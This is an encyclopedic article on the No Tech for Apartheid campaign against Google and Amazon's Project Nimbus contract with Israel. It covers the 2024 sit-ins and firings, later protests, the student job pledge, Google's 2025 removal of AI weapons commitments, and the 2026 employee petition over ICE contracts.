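# No Tech for Apartheid after the 2024 Google firings

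## Project Nimbus, the campaign and the April 2024 firings

No Tech for Apartheid is a campaign by technology workers and advocacy groups to make Google and Amazon give up Project Nimbus, their contract to supply cloud computing and artificial intelligence services to the Israeli government. The campaign began in 2021, the year the companies won the contract. On April 16, 2024, Google employees in the campaign held sit-ins at company offices in New York and California. Within about a week, Google had fired some 50 people, according to the campaign.

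### The contract

Under Project Nimbus, Israel's ministries and public bodies rent storage, processing power and software from the data centers of Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for a combined $1.2 billion. Israel can extend the first term of seven years to as many as 23, "with limited ability for Google to walk away," according to an internal Google report obtained for The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google estimated that an Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from sales to the state, banks and private companies.

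Israel's Finance Ministry ran the tender, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described Nimbus as a request for proposals from that ministry. The Israeli government's description, which KQED quoted, also lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the partners leading the project. HR Dive, citing The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024), noted that at least two of the country's leading state-owned weapons makers must buy any cloud services they need from Google and Amazon.

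The campaign wants the companies to stop serving the Israeli military, so the contract's terms on refusing service matter more to it than the price. A joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, published in October 2025 and republished by The Wire, gave the fullest account of these terms. The reporters worked from leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalized version of the contract. The contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when that use breaks the companies' own terms of service. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. A company that cut off a customer would face a lawsuit for breach and heavy financial penalties.

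The officials who drafted these clauses worried that a foreign court might order a company to limit service, or that a company might do so on its own under pressure from employees or shareholders. The contract therefore included protection against this kind of pressure before No Tech for Apartheid existed.

The same documents describe a payment code that the contract calls "special compensation" and the reporters call a wink. If a foreign court makes Google or Amazon hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel, the company must send Israel a small payment within 24 hours. The amount represents the dialing code of the court's country, so 1,000 shekels stands for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the gag order rules out that signal too, the company pays 100,000 shekels, about $30,000. Neither company answered when the reporters asked whether it had ever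 used the code. Amazon said it has no processes for circumventing its confidentiality obligations, and Google called the suggestion of illegal activity "absurd." The Finance Ministry said it was baseless to insinuate that Israel compels companies to break the law.

The evidence for the no-restriction clauses comes from more than one leak. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites a 63-page overview of the contract on the Israeli government's procurement site, which says that a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" are the only terms that apply. Google staff wrote before the bid that the company would be "not permitted to restrict" what the government, including the Defense Ministry and the security service Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. Google maintains that its standard terms and its Acceptable Use Policy govern Nimbus.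 It responded to each of these stories with nearly the same statement, ending "Nothing has changed," and would not discuss the adjusted terms.

In September 2025 Microsoft, which had lost the Nimbus tender, revoked the Israeli military's access to some of its products after the same three outlets reported that Israel was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Under the clauses, Google and Amazon would breach their contract by doing the same, which leaves them few options between meeting the campaign's demand and changing nothing.

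### The dispute over military use

Google usually tells critics that Nimbus is not meant for "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" related to weapons or intelligence work. (A workload is a program or computing job that a customer runs on the cloud.) In early April 2024, a spokesperson gave finance, healthcare, transportation and education as examples of the ministries involved.

Days later, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* described a draft contract dated March 27, 2024. According to the draft, the Ministry of Defense already had its own "landing zone" in Google Cloud, a secure entry point for storing data and using AI services. The ministry wanted help opening it to "multiple units," and Google was to bill it more than $1 million for the consulting, after a 15 percent discount under the Nimbus framework. The copy was unsigned, but a Google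 employee had commented that the parties would sign offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal." The draft did not specify any military application, and TIME reported no evidence that Israel was using Google Cloud to choose targets.

In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on internal documents from the war. According to Engadget's summary, *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*, an employee in Google's cloud division pressed colleagues soon after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 to give the Defense Ministry more access to Vertex, Google's platform for building AI applications, and warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon. As late as November 2024 there was another request, this time for access to Google's Gemini models for the IDF, which wanted to build its own assistant for processing documents and audio. How the military used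 the earlier access remains unclear.

Israeli officials have been less reserved. Gaby Portnoy, head of the National Cyber Directorate, told a conference in 2024 that thanks to Nimbus "phenomenal things are happening during combat." Ynetnews' *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* reported the remark alongside the Post's findings. An Israeli army commander credited the cloud companies' services with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

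Google may be right that Nimbus carries nothing classified, but the Israeli military is still a customer. According to internal reports that The Intercept obtained, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the Defense Ministry and Shin Bet, while classified work falls under a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Nobody has shown publicly that a Google service contributed to a particular strike, but Google would struggle to rule it out because its staff expected "very limited visibility" into what the customer did. Business for Social Responsibility, the consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, had recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military.

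### Insiders and outsiders

The campaign formed soon after the contract became public. In October 2021, Google and Amazon employees published an anonymous open letter against the contract, and two advocacy groups, the Muslim-led MPower Change and the Jewish-led Jewish Voice for Peace, joined them. *Google Workers Protest Cloud Contract With Israel’s Government* (Haskins, 2024) describes the campaign as a coalition of tech workers and organizers from the two groups. Employees could talk to colleagues at work and confront executives in person, but they risked their jobs by doing so. The advocacy groups had neither that access nor that risk.

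Shortly before the sit-ins, the campaign included only around 40 Google staff, according to a TIME figure repeated in The Business Standard's *Google workers protest $1.2 billion 'Project Nimbus' contract with Israel*. Many employees had never heard of the contract. Zelda Montes, a software engineer at YouTube, had worked for the company since 2022 but learned of Nimbus only about six months before the sit-ins and joined the campaign at once, according to OPB's *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (2024).

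The war in Gaza made the members bolder. On March 4, 2024, Eddie Hatfield, a 23-year-old Google Cloud engineer, interrupted a conference promoting the Israeli tech industry, shouting that he refused to build technology for genocide. Google fired him, and two other employees resigned in protest over the following weeks. According to the campaign, no executive had replied to three years of objections.

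### The sit-ins and the dismissals

On April 16 employees occupied part of Google's New York offices and, in Sunnyvale, California, the office of Google Cloud chief executive Thomas Kurian. They said they would not leave until the company pulled out of the contract, according to Common Dreams' *Workers Stage Sit-Ins to Demand Google End Israeli Cloud Contract* (2024). The livestreamed sit-ins lasted nearly ten hours and ended when police arrested nine people for trespassing. Google put several workers on leave and dismissed 28 the next evening, according to Alba and Love's *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (2024).

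Google said the protesters physically impeded other employees, kept them from reaching its facilities and refused several requests to leave. On April 18 Pichai told staff not to use the company to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics." The following week, after further investigation, Google dismissed more people. It gave no number, but the campaign counted about 20, which brought its count of firings to around 50. Google said some took longer to identify because they wore masks and no badges.

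The campaign said from the start that Google had fired people who took no part in the sit-ins. Workers told Alba and Love that some of those dismissed had been outside the offices, and that security staff had scanned only some participants' badges. The most detailed account comes from a Palestinian-American employee who used the name Oreo, whom Berger (2024) quoted at length in *Ex-Googler and Palestinian-American fired for opposing Project Nimbus speaks out*. He said he went into the building briefly to meet the protesters and pose for a group photo, then left and did not return. He also described chanting and holding a sign by a bush, away from the walkways and from the offices where the protest took place. He said he was fired by email and that nobody had asked him any questions.

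Google replied that every person it fired had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings," that it had "confirmed and reconfirmed this," and that claims to the contrary were "just nonsense." Berger (2024) reported in *‘These mass, illegal firings will not stop us’* that Google cited livestream video and complaints from coworkers.

The two accounts differ less than their tone suggests. Oreo agrees that he was briefly inside with the protesters, so the dispute is largely about how little involvement Google counted as disruptive. The workers' case is weaker on the sit-ins themselves. One worker told Alba and Love that the protesters left as soon as anyone asked them to, which is hard to reconcile with nine arrests for trespassing.

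### The complaint to the labor board

On April 29, 2024, the workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces employees' right to organize, to get their jobs back. The complaint covered about 50 people whom Google had fired or placed on leave. It described the sit-ins as a "peaceful, non-disruptive protest" directly connected to the employees' work, according to Claims Journal's *Fired Google Workers Ousted Over Israeli Contract Protests File Complaint* (2024).

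The legal argument depends on linking the protest to working conditions. US law protects employees, unionized or not, when they act together over their working conditions, but it does not protect political protest as such. John Logan, a labor professor at San Francisco State University, told Alba and Love that tech workers could argue that having a say in how others use what they build is a workplace issue.

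It is not known whether the board accepted this for the Google workers. As of December 2026, no ruling, settlement or dismissal in their case is publicly known. The case may still have been closed, because workers can withdraw a charge, and a regional office can dismiss one, without any announcement.

The closest comparison is a case against Microsoft, and it is discouraging for the Google workers. In a memo released in 2026, an NLRB attorney concluded that Microsoft had acted lawfully when it fired two workers who had organized a protest over Gaza at its headquarters, because the protest lacked a clear enough tie to their work, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. Such a memo is legal advice within the agency and does not bind the board. The Google workers might also show a closer tie, since they were protesting a contract that their employer was carrying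 out.

Two other cases against Google are easy to confuse with the group's complaint to the NLRB over the firings. NLRB's *Google* (2024) records a charge about coercive workplace rules, filed in August 2024, that led to a settlement agreement in March 2025. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court let part of one former employee's civil retaliation suit go forward. That ruling does not settle the group's complaint.

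### What the campaign lost

Google dismissed more people than the campaign had recently counted as members there. Some of those fired may have been supporters who had never joined, so the two figures don't show how many organizers remained, and no published count does either. The dismissed workers lost their office badges and their accounts on the internal forums where employees were arguing about the war that same week. They also lost daily contact with colleagues who, like Montes a few months earlier, might not have known that the contract existed. The advocacy groups could not provide this access. Some of the fired workers went on protesting, but they now had to reach Google's staff from outside the building.

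## Rallies outside Google and the student job pledge

On May 14, 2024, four weeks after the firings, protesters blocked an entrance to Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference in Mountain View, California. The fired workers had lost access to Google's offices, but they could still protest in the street outside the conference, where thousands of developers were due that morning.

### The blockade at Google I/O

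The protest lasted from about 8:30 to 11 a.m. Demonstrators, some with fake blood on their shirts, chained themselves together across one of the public entrances and held up a banner reading "Stop Fueling Genocide." Google security sent a long line of attendees to a different entrance. A second crowd chanted and drummed at the nearby junction of Amphitheatre Parkway and Shoreline Boulevard as cars drove in, the Mountain View Voice reported. San José Spotlight reported that the protesters kept their distance from the guards, who did not let them onto the campus.

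The morning keynote went ahead. Euronews' *Activists disrupt Google conference to protest against ties to Israel* (2024) reported no noticeable effect on attendance or the enthusiasm of the crowd inside. Unlike the employees at the April sit-ins, the protesters left on their own, after two and a half hours, and the local reports mention no arrests.

Crowd estimates vary considerably. CBS News (2024) reported "dozens." KTVU's *Pro-Palestinian activists gather outside Google developer conference* reported 80 to 100 people at the blocked entrance by 9:30 a.m., NBC Bay Area more than 100, and KQED "hundreds." Much of the gap is probably because a reporter at the entrance would have missed the crowd at the junction. A total in the low hundreds would fit most of the reports.

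Several Bay Area groups held the protest under the name No Tech for Genocide. KTVU named the Palestinian Youth Movement and the Arab Resource Organizing Center (AROC) as the organizers. Other participants included Bay Area Palestine Solidarity, the International Jewish Anti-Zionist Network and the local branch of Jewish Voice for Peace, one of the two advocacy groups behind No Tech for Apartheid. The campaign was there too, since KQED photographed protesters holding a "No Tech for Apartheid" banner. It shared the work with local groups that had their own members and did not depend on access to Google's offices.

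The two former employees whom reporters quoted most had left Google well before April. Roni Zeiger, a doctor who worked on health projects there from 2006 to 2012, told KQED that the company's technology was now doing "exactly the opposite" of what Zeiger's team had tried to do, and that the firings were part of the reason for coming. Ariel Koren, a former marketing manager, left in 2022 after opposing Nimbus. Koren said Google told her that her job was moving to Brazil and gave her less than a month to move with it or lose it. KQED had reported in January that Google and federal labor regulators both denied this was retaliation.

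KTVU reported that some of the protest's organizers were among the workers fired in April, but did not name them. The Times of Israel's *Hundreds protest business deal with Israel at Google conference* (2024) mentioned current employees in the crowd, also without naming them. Five months earlier, at a rally outside Google's San Francisco offices, two of the company's software engineers, Valerie Kuan and Khaled Allen, had spoken to KQED under their own names. The difference may be chance, because reporters often talk to whomever the organizers put forward. Still, after April a current employee had good reason to stay anonymous. Koren said at the blockade that Google's attempt to create a "chilling effect" among its workers was failing, but the coverage of that day offers little support for this.

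The campaign had used blockades before the firings. In August 2023, more than 20 activists locked arms and chained themselves to fixtures at the Moscone Center in San Francisco during Google Cloud Next, the cloud division's conference. MPower Change's press release, *‘Google Profits From Apartheid’*, said Google workers had joined them and listed AROC's spokesperson, Wassim Hage, as the local contact. Hage spoke for AROC again at Google I/O. When the campaign lost people inside Google, it could still rely on partners with experience running blockades.

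Police arrested Hasan Ibraheem, a 23-year-old engineer, at the New York sit-in, and Google fired him the next day. In KQED's *The Tech Employees Who Want to Sever Silicon Valley’s Deep Ties* (2024), he said the campaign did not expect any single action to make the companies drop their deals with Israel, but hoped each one would encourage more tech workers to speak out. Rachael Myrow, the KQED editor who interviewed him, thought the money involved made tech companies unlikely to divest.

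The blockade had at least a small effect by Ibraheem's standard. Mira Zyra, a website developer attending the conference, had not known the protest was coming. She found it "a bit odd and uncomfortable" but told San José Spotlight that she now felt compelled to learn about the issue in depth. Another attendee, Oscar Garcia, told NBC Bay Area that the protesters were free to speak but that he had "a little problem" with their interrupting the event for others. These two interviews show only that the protest reached some people in the industry. Google did not answer the local outlets' requests for comment that day.

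### Rallies at Google's offices

After No Tech for Apartheid's December 2023 rally in San Francisco, Google told KQED that the people campaigning against Nimbus "largely don't work at Google." KQED found that most of the crowd that evening did not work there, though some did. Google dismissed some 50 people the following spring, which left fewer employees among the campaigners.

Protesters returned to Google's San Francisco office in June 2024, while the campaign was gathering signatures for its student pledge. The rally drew much less coverage than the blockade.

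A rally planned for New York a year later is harder to attribute to No Tech for Apartheid. On June 5, 2025, the digital rights group Fight for the Future announced a protest outside Google's New York offices for the next day, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, was to hold its annual shareholder meeting. No news report seems to have confirmed that the protest took place. The announcement, *Tech Workers, Shareholders, and Civil Society All Call For Big Tech Accountability*, presented the rally as part of a wider campaign against Google, Meta and PayPal, endorsed by 15 organizations. It referred to tech workers in general but did not mention No Tech for Apartheid.

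The same announcement described a shareholder resolution that named Project Nimbus and called on Alphabet to pay for an independent report on whether its services in conflict zones contributed to mass human rights violations. The public might have learned more from such a report about how Israel uses Google's services, but the contract would still have barred Google from restricting that use.

### The student pledge

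The campaign also tried to reach Google's future employees. Students who sign its pledge promise not to take jobs or internships at Google or Amazon until the companies cancel Nimbus. MPower Change, the other advocacy group behind the campaign, hosts the form. Its *Take the Student Pledge* says the aim is to "disrupt the tech-talent pipeline" on university campuses and cites student divestment campaigns against apartheid South Africa as a model.

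More than 550 students had signed the pledge in 2022, two years before the firings, according to The New Arab's *Hundreds of students boycott graduate jobs at Google, Amazon*. By June 2024, 1,134 people from more than 120 universities had signed, against a goal of 1,200, according to a copy of an Android Headlines article on Gamecytus (2024). Engadget's *More than 1,000 students pledge not to work at Google and Amazon*, relaying a report by WIRED, lists students at Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, the University of San Francisco and San Francisco State University among the signers.

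The number of signers roughly doubled in two years. The war in Gaza and the publicity around the firings probably helped, but without a count from early 2024 there is no way to tell how many people signed because of either. The campaign had also begun addressing young people who weren't students. The signers called themselves "students in STEM and beyond" in the 2022 text and "young people and students in STEM and beyond" in the 2024 version, and Engadget described them as students and young workers. An undated copy of the form shows a goal of 1,400 but no number of signatures, so the campaign may later have raised its target.

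A pledge like this hurts an employer only if the signers would otherwise have taken its jobs and it struggles to replace them. Neither is known. Signers described themselves as STEM students or young workers, but there are no published figures on how many had applied to Google or Amazon, received offers or turned one down. They came from more than 120 universities, with an average of fewer than ten per campus, while Google and Amazon are among the largest employers of STEM graduates. Students who sign give up nothing until they receive an offer, and nobody can enforce the promise then.

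The idea behind the pledge is sounder than one would guess from these numbers. Catherine Fisk, a professor of labor law at Berkeley, told KQED in January 2024 that employees have no legal right to refuse certain kinds of work unless they have negotiated one. But she thought software engineers arguably had more power in the labor market than most US employees, despite recent layoffs, and said Google might let them refuse projects that conflict with their values "for the sake of attracting top talent." The pledge could win that concession only if enough of the students Google most wanted to hire refused jobs there for its recruiters to notice, and there is no public sign that this happened.

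The pledge may have helped the campaign more as a mailing list than as a job boycott. Anyone who signs agrees to receive emails from MPower Change, Jewish Voice for Peace and the Athena Coalition, so the organizers could contact sympathetic students at many universities. The campaign had just lost dozens of supporters inside Google, and more than a thousand contacts were useful even if few of those people would ever have worked there.

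Unlike the students who signed the pledge, Ibraheem had already lost a job at Google. He was looking for work and told KQED that he would be "a lot more conscious" about which company he chose. Myrow said Ibraheem was considering a smaller firm or a nonprofit.

### The Stanford walkout

Two years later, on June 14, 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the commencement speech at Stanford, one of the universities on Engadget's list. As he took the stage, between 100 and 200 students walked out of the stadium with Palestinian flags, blowing whistles and chanting "Free Palestine," Fortune (2026) reported. Others booed. Some of the signs concerned Google's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which protesters had come to oppose along with Nimbus.

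The students who left held their own ceremony, which they called the People's Commencement, in a grove outside the stadium. It included student speeches, poetry, music and an address by Mahmoud Khalil, the Columbia University protest organizer whom ICE detained in 2025. Amanda Campos, a graduating student who helped organize the event, said that putting Pichai on a stage amounted to "washing over human rights violations," according to The Stanford Daily's *Google CEO addresses graduates amid student walkout* (2026).

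No Tech for Apartheid organized the walkout with Stanford's chapter of Students for Justice in Palestine. A report on index.vn, apparently a repost from TechCrunch, also listed Tech for Liberation as an organizer. The Stanford Daily described No Tech for Apartheid as a group of current and former Google and Amazon workers. The only member it quoted, Nur Iren, said she had quit Google the previous August. She called it disrespectful to make graduates "sit and listen to this war profiteer." None of the coverage connects the walkout to the job pledge or shows how many of the students had signed it.

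Students had also walked out of Stanford's commencements in 2024 and 2025 in similar numbers, according to a second Fortune (2026) article, so neither Pichai's presence nor the campaign's help seems to have made the 2026 protest noticeably larger. Only about 3 to 6 percent of the nearly 3,600 graduating students who attended that year left. The campaign could, however, connect an established student protest to the business of that year's speaker.

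The walkout drew much attention, some of it hostile. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called the students "biased, idiotic, shortsighted, and very selfish" on X and accused them of ignoring the three billion poorest people, who he said could benefit from AI. The reports mention no penalty for those who took part.

Pichai was much milder. He told The Stanford Daily that he was glad the students could "express their concerns in a peaceful way," although in April 2024 he had told his own staff not to use the company to debate politics. He conceded nothing about the contracts, saying that Google has "standard tools" that are available to everyone. That may describe the software fairly, but it leaves out the adjusted terms of service that The Intercept reported for Nimbus.

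## Google's 2025 AI Principles and organizing among its staff

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted a list of four kinds of AI it had promised not to build. The list had been part of the company's public AI Principles since 2018, when Google adopted the principles after staff protested a Pentagon contract. No Tech for Apartheid responded within a week. The campaign's best-documented actions inside Google over the following year were two statements, an essay and a petition.

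### What Google removed

The Pentagon contract was part of Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Employees protested, some resigned, and Google said it would not renew the work. Days later it published the principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue," Google ruled out:

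- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that breaks international norms
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or international law

The list did not rule out military customers, and in the same post Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. Google also said it would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building custom ones, which could permit a cloud contract like Nimbus. The lines on surveillance and human rights supported an employee's objection to Nimbus better than the line on weapons did.

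Google explained the deletion in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. They added that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security." In place of the list, Google promised to assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, told employees that "a lot has changed since 2018" and that Google's role in those conversations was good for society.

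The new principles still mention human rights. But *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the reference "almost meaningless" because Google had replaced a promise not to build certain things with a promise of due diligence to "align with" human rights.

How much the staff lost depends on how well the old principles had worked. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* acknowledged that it was unclear how far Google had followed them, but noted that workers had at least been able to cite them when objecting to a project. Employees can still argue that a project is harmful, but they can no longer point to a company rule that forbids it. A February 19 letter to Pichai, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), also mentioned the concerns of current and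 former employees and asked for written answers about the new policy.

### The campaign's call to action

No Tech for Apartheid's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), a statement dated February 11, argued that executives had dropped the restrictions to win military contracts. Google's explanation partly supports this, since it named national security as one purpose of the AI it wanted to build. The timing is also consistent with the argument, because Google made the change about two weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted.

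The campaign's other evidence is weaker. Google was winding down its diversity programs that same week, and the campaign said in its statement that Fiona Cicconi, the head of human resources, had told staff this would insulate government contracts from "risk." In her memo, which Alex Heath obtained for The Verge, Cicconi did give Google's status as a federal contractor as a reason, along with court decisions and executive orders. But the memo was about hiring targets. It suggests that Google wanted to protect its federal business in general, and it doesn't show why the company rewrote its AI policy.

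The campaign said, without giving a source, that the Department of Defense accounted for 90 percent of the value of government contracts involving AI. The figure most likely comes from Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, a study of federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The study found that the department accounted for 87 percent of contract value, but only within professional, scientific and technical services, the category that made up over 95 percent of the spending. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), which updated the study, rounded this to "nearly 90%."

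If that is the source, the campaign's figure was out of date and probably too low. Across all categories, Larson and colleagues put the department's share at 76 percent for the older contracts and 95 percent for the newer ones. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) put it at 98.9 percent by 2026. These later percentages are based on the most the contracts could be worth, which is far more than the government had committed. In the 2024 study, the maximum was $4.6 billion and the commitments were $675 million. The keyword search may also have included some companies because they had "AI" in their names, since AI Solutions and AI Signal Research were among the leading vendors. Even so, a company that wanted a large share of federal AI spending would have to sell to the military.

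Google was already selling general cloud services to the military under its 2018 principles, so it didn't need to rewrite them to do that. *GBye From Zora*, a farewell letter to colleagues from an organizer fired in April 2024, mentions the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion in which Google is one of four suppliers. The change made more difference to work that the 2018 principles had excluded. In late April 2026, Google signed an agreement that allows the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose," including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). This agreement would have been hard to reconcile with the 2018 principles. It makes the campaign's explanation for the change more convincing than it was in February 2025, although Google's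 motive is still an inference.

No Tech for Apartheid also said in the statement that the firing of 50 colleagues "proves that worker organizing is a major threat to their business model." The firings don't prove that, because a company may punish a sit-in to keep order or deter the next one without fearing for its revenue. Google fired people after an occupation of its offices, and its head of security, Chris Rackow, warned remaining staff that it would keep acting against "disruptive behavior," Fortune (2024) reported. The group also said that executives had shown they "can resist pressure to pull out" of such contracts, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that organizing is a major threat.

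The Nimbus contract is better evidence for the claim because its drafters did guard against employee pressure, but the same terms make it costly for the companies to give in. Zora, who took part in the sit-in in Thomas Kurian's office, was more sober than the statement. Zora wrote that the participants all knew they would not stop the violence in Gaza in time, and that it is hard to take part "when you don't have the power to win."

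The campaign called for "a mass response" by workers, which it described as the only way to stop executives from abandoning basic ethics. The best support for this claim is Maven, where staff pressure helped to end Google's part in a military program and produced a written policy. But Maven was an easier case than Nimbus, since Google only had to let a contract run out, and the policy lasted less than seven years. Human Rights Watch instead concluded from the deletion that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law. Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off some Israeli military access followed press investigations as well as protests by Microsoft workers, which also weakens the claim that worker action is the only way. Worker action may well be necessary to end Nimbus, but it has not been shown to be enough.

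### Wiz and the essay in The Nation

On March 18, 2025, Google announced that it would buy Wiz, a cloud security company whose Israeli founders had served in Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit. Google workers in the campaign condemned the deal the next day in No Tech for Apartheid's *On Google Cloud’s acquisition of Israeli start-up Wiz* (2025). They correctly described the deal as Google's largest acquisition to date, but put the price at $33 billion instead of the $32 billion Google had announced.

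The statement objected to the Wiz purchase as a further investment in Israel, without claiming that Wiz had any part in Nimbus. It also mentioned a lease on 60,000 square meters of office space in Tel Aviv. The workers said they would force Google to end Nimbus "and end its business with Israel," a much larger demand than cancelling one contract. Colleagues who disliked military work but had no objection to an office in Tel Aviv would also be harder to persuade.

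On April 16, the first anniversary of the sit-ins, The Nation published a more personal appeal, Emma Jackson's essay *I've Worked at Google for Decades. I'm Sickened by What It's Doing* (Jackson, 2025). Jackson wrote that she had joined when Google had a few thousand employees and was speaking publicly for the first time in more than 20 years there. She organized with both No Tech for Apartheid and the Alphabet Workers Union. She had helped campaign against Maven and had raised her objections through official internal channels for years.

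Jackson called for an "AI arms embargo" and linked Nimbus to Google's partnership with the arms maker Lockheed Martin and its work with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to add AI to surveillance towers on the Mexican border. Her essay carried a different kind of risk from the anonymous statements because she published it under her own name, as a current employee, a year after Google had fired some 50 people.

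Unlike the sit-ins and the blockade at Google I/O, these three actions disrupted nothing. They also took few people to produce, so they are weak evidence of how many employees agreed with them. The campaign got a better measure of employee support in February 2026.

### The petition on ICE and CBP

Opposition to the Trump administration's deportation campaign grew quickly in January 2026, including at technology companies, after federal immigration officers shot and killed two US citizens in Minneapolis. On February 3, Google workers in No Tech for Apartheid began circulating a petition about the company's business with ICE, CBP and their parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security.

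According to No Tech for Apartheid's *1000+ Google Workers Demand End To Company’s ICE Contracts* (2026), the petition demanded that executives acknowledge the raids, hold a question-and-answer session about the contracts, protect all workers from ICE, and disclose Google's involvement in immigration enforcement, surveillance and war. It also called on Google to "divest from these partnerships." The complaint went beyond cloud services. Futurism mentioned that the Google Play store blocked apps that track ICE agents and that YouTube ran advertisements in which ICE urged immigrants to "self-deport."

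An organizer told Business Insider, for *800 Google employees demand an end to any cloud contracts with ICE*, that more than 800 people had signed the letter in under 48 hours, all of them full-time employees and nearly 30 percent from Google Cloud. The count was over 900 on February 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026), and over 1,000 by February 9, according to Democracy Now!'s *More Than 1,000 Google Workers Call On Company to Cancel Contracts* (2026). The highest published figure, in WBLS's *Google Workers Sign Letter Opposing Company’s Partnership With ICE, DHS*, is over 1,300, but it includes contractors.

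Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed roughly 190,000 people at the time, so 1,000 signers were about 0.5 percent of the staff, and 1,300 would be about 0.7 percent. The reported share from Google Cloud would mean that about 240 of the first 800 signers worked in the division that sells Nimbus and the federal cloud contracts, but the organizer is the only source for that share.

The petition wasn't unusually large by Google's standards either. In 2019 more than 800 employees signed a petition against working for the same agencies, according to KQED's *Google Employees Call for Pledge Not to Work With ICE*, and Google was then a much smaller company. A group called Googlers for Human Rights ran that petition. No Tech for Apartheid had about 40 members at Google shortly before the firings, but by 2026 it could reach more than 1,000 Google employees in a week.

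Google workers organized the 2026 petition, and according to the organizer, the first 800 signers were all employees. Google told KQED in December 2023 that the people organizing against Nimbus "largely don't work at Google." That may have been true at the time, but it would be wrong about this petition.

The campaign can't claim much of a mandate from the petition, however. None of the four demands named Nimbus. No Tech for Apartheid made the connection in its press release, where a worker identified as S.P. said that the same technology serves both ICE and Israel. But an employee could have signed out of anger over Minneapolis without having a view on the Israeli contract. More than 99 percent of the workforce did not sign. Some of them surely disagreed, others never saw the petition, and some may have been afraid to sign, as S.P. was to speak openly. The campaign does speak for a minority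 of Google's staff, though nobody knows how large, and it found more support on immigration enforcement than it had shown on Nimbus.

Google declined to comment to Bloomberg, and HCAMag's *More than 1,000 Google workers raise alarm over company's links to ICE* reported that the company had not publicly addressed the demands in detail. *Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace*, published as the number of workers involved passed 1,200, reported employees' complaint that Google was removing critical posts from internal forums.

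The petition's signers may have had little legal protection. In *Google employees signed a petition opposing the company's ties to ICE*, employment lawyer Steven Nevolis told HR Brew that the petition seemed to object to how Google does business rather than to working conditions. That fits most of the text, but his reading seems too sweeping for the demand that Google protect its workers from immigration raids, which is about safety at work. That demand tied the petition more closely to working conditions than a protest about Gaza alone would have been.

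### Dissent at Google DeepMind

Employees of Google DeepMind, the London-based AI laboratory, also objected to Google's military work. Their concerns overlapped with the campaign's, but No Tech for Apartheid is not known to have helped organize their efforts.

In May 2024, a few weeks after the firings, about 200 DeepMind employees, around 5 percent of the division, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations. That was a far larger share than the share of Google's whole workforce that later signed the ICE petition. The signatories wrote that their concerns were not "about the geopolitics of any particular conflict," though the letter linked to TIME's reporting on Nimbus, according to The Verge's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*.

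The Pentagon agreement of April 2026 revived the argument. Breese reported that more than 600 Google employees had written to Pichai to oppose it, but Google signed anyway. A researcher who then resigned from DeepMind wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he had sent Hassabis a proposal for limits on military use. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing more came of it before Google signed.

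In early May, DeepMind staff in the UK asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Among other demands, they wanted Google to end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military and to restore the promise it had deleted in 2025. Recognition would cover around 1,000 people. Computer Weekly reported that 98 percent of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted supported the request, while a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize." Only union members took part in the ballot, so both statements can be true.

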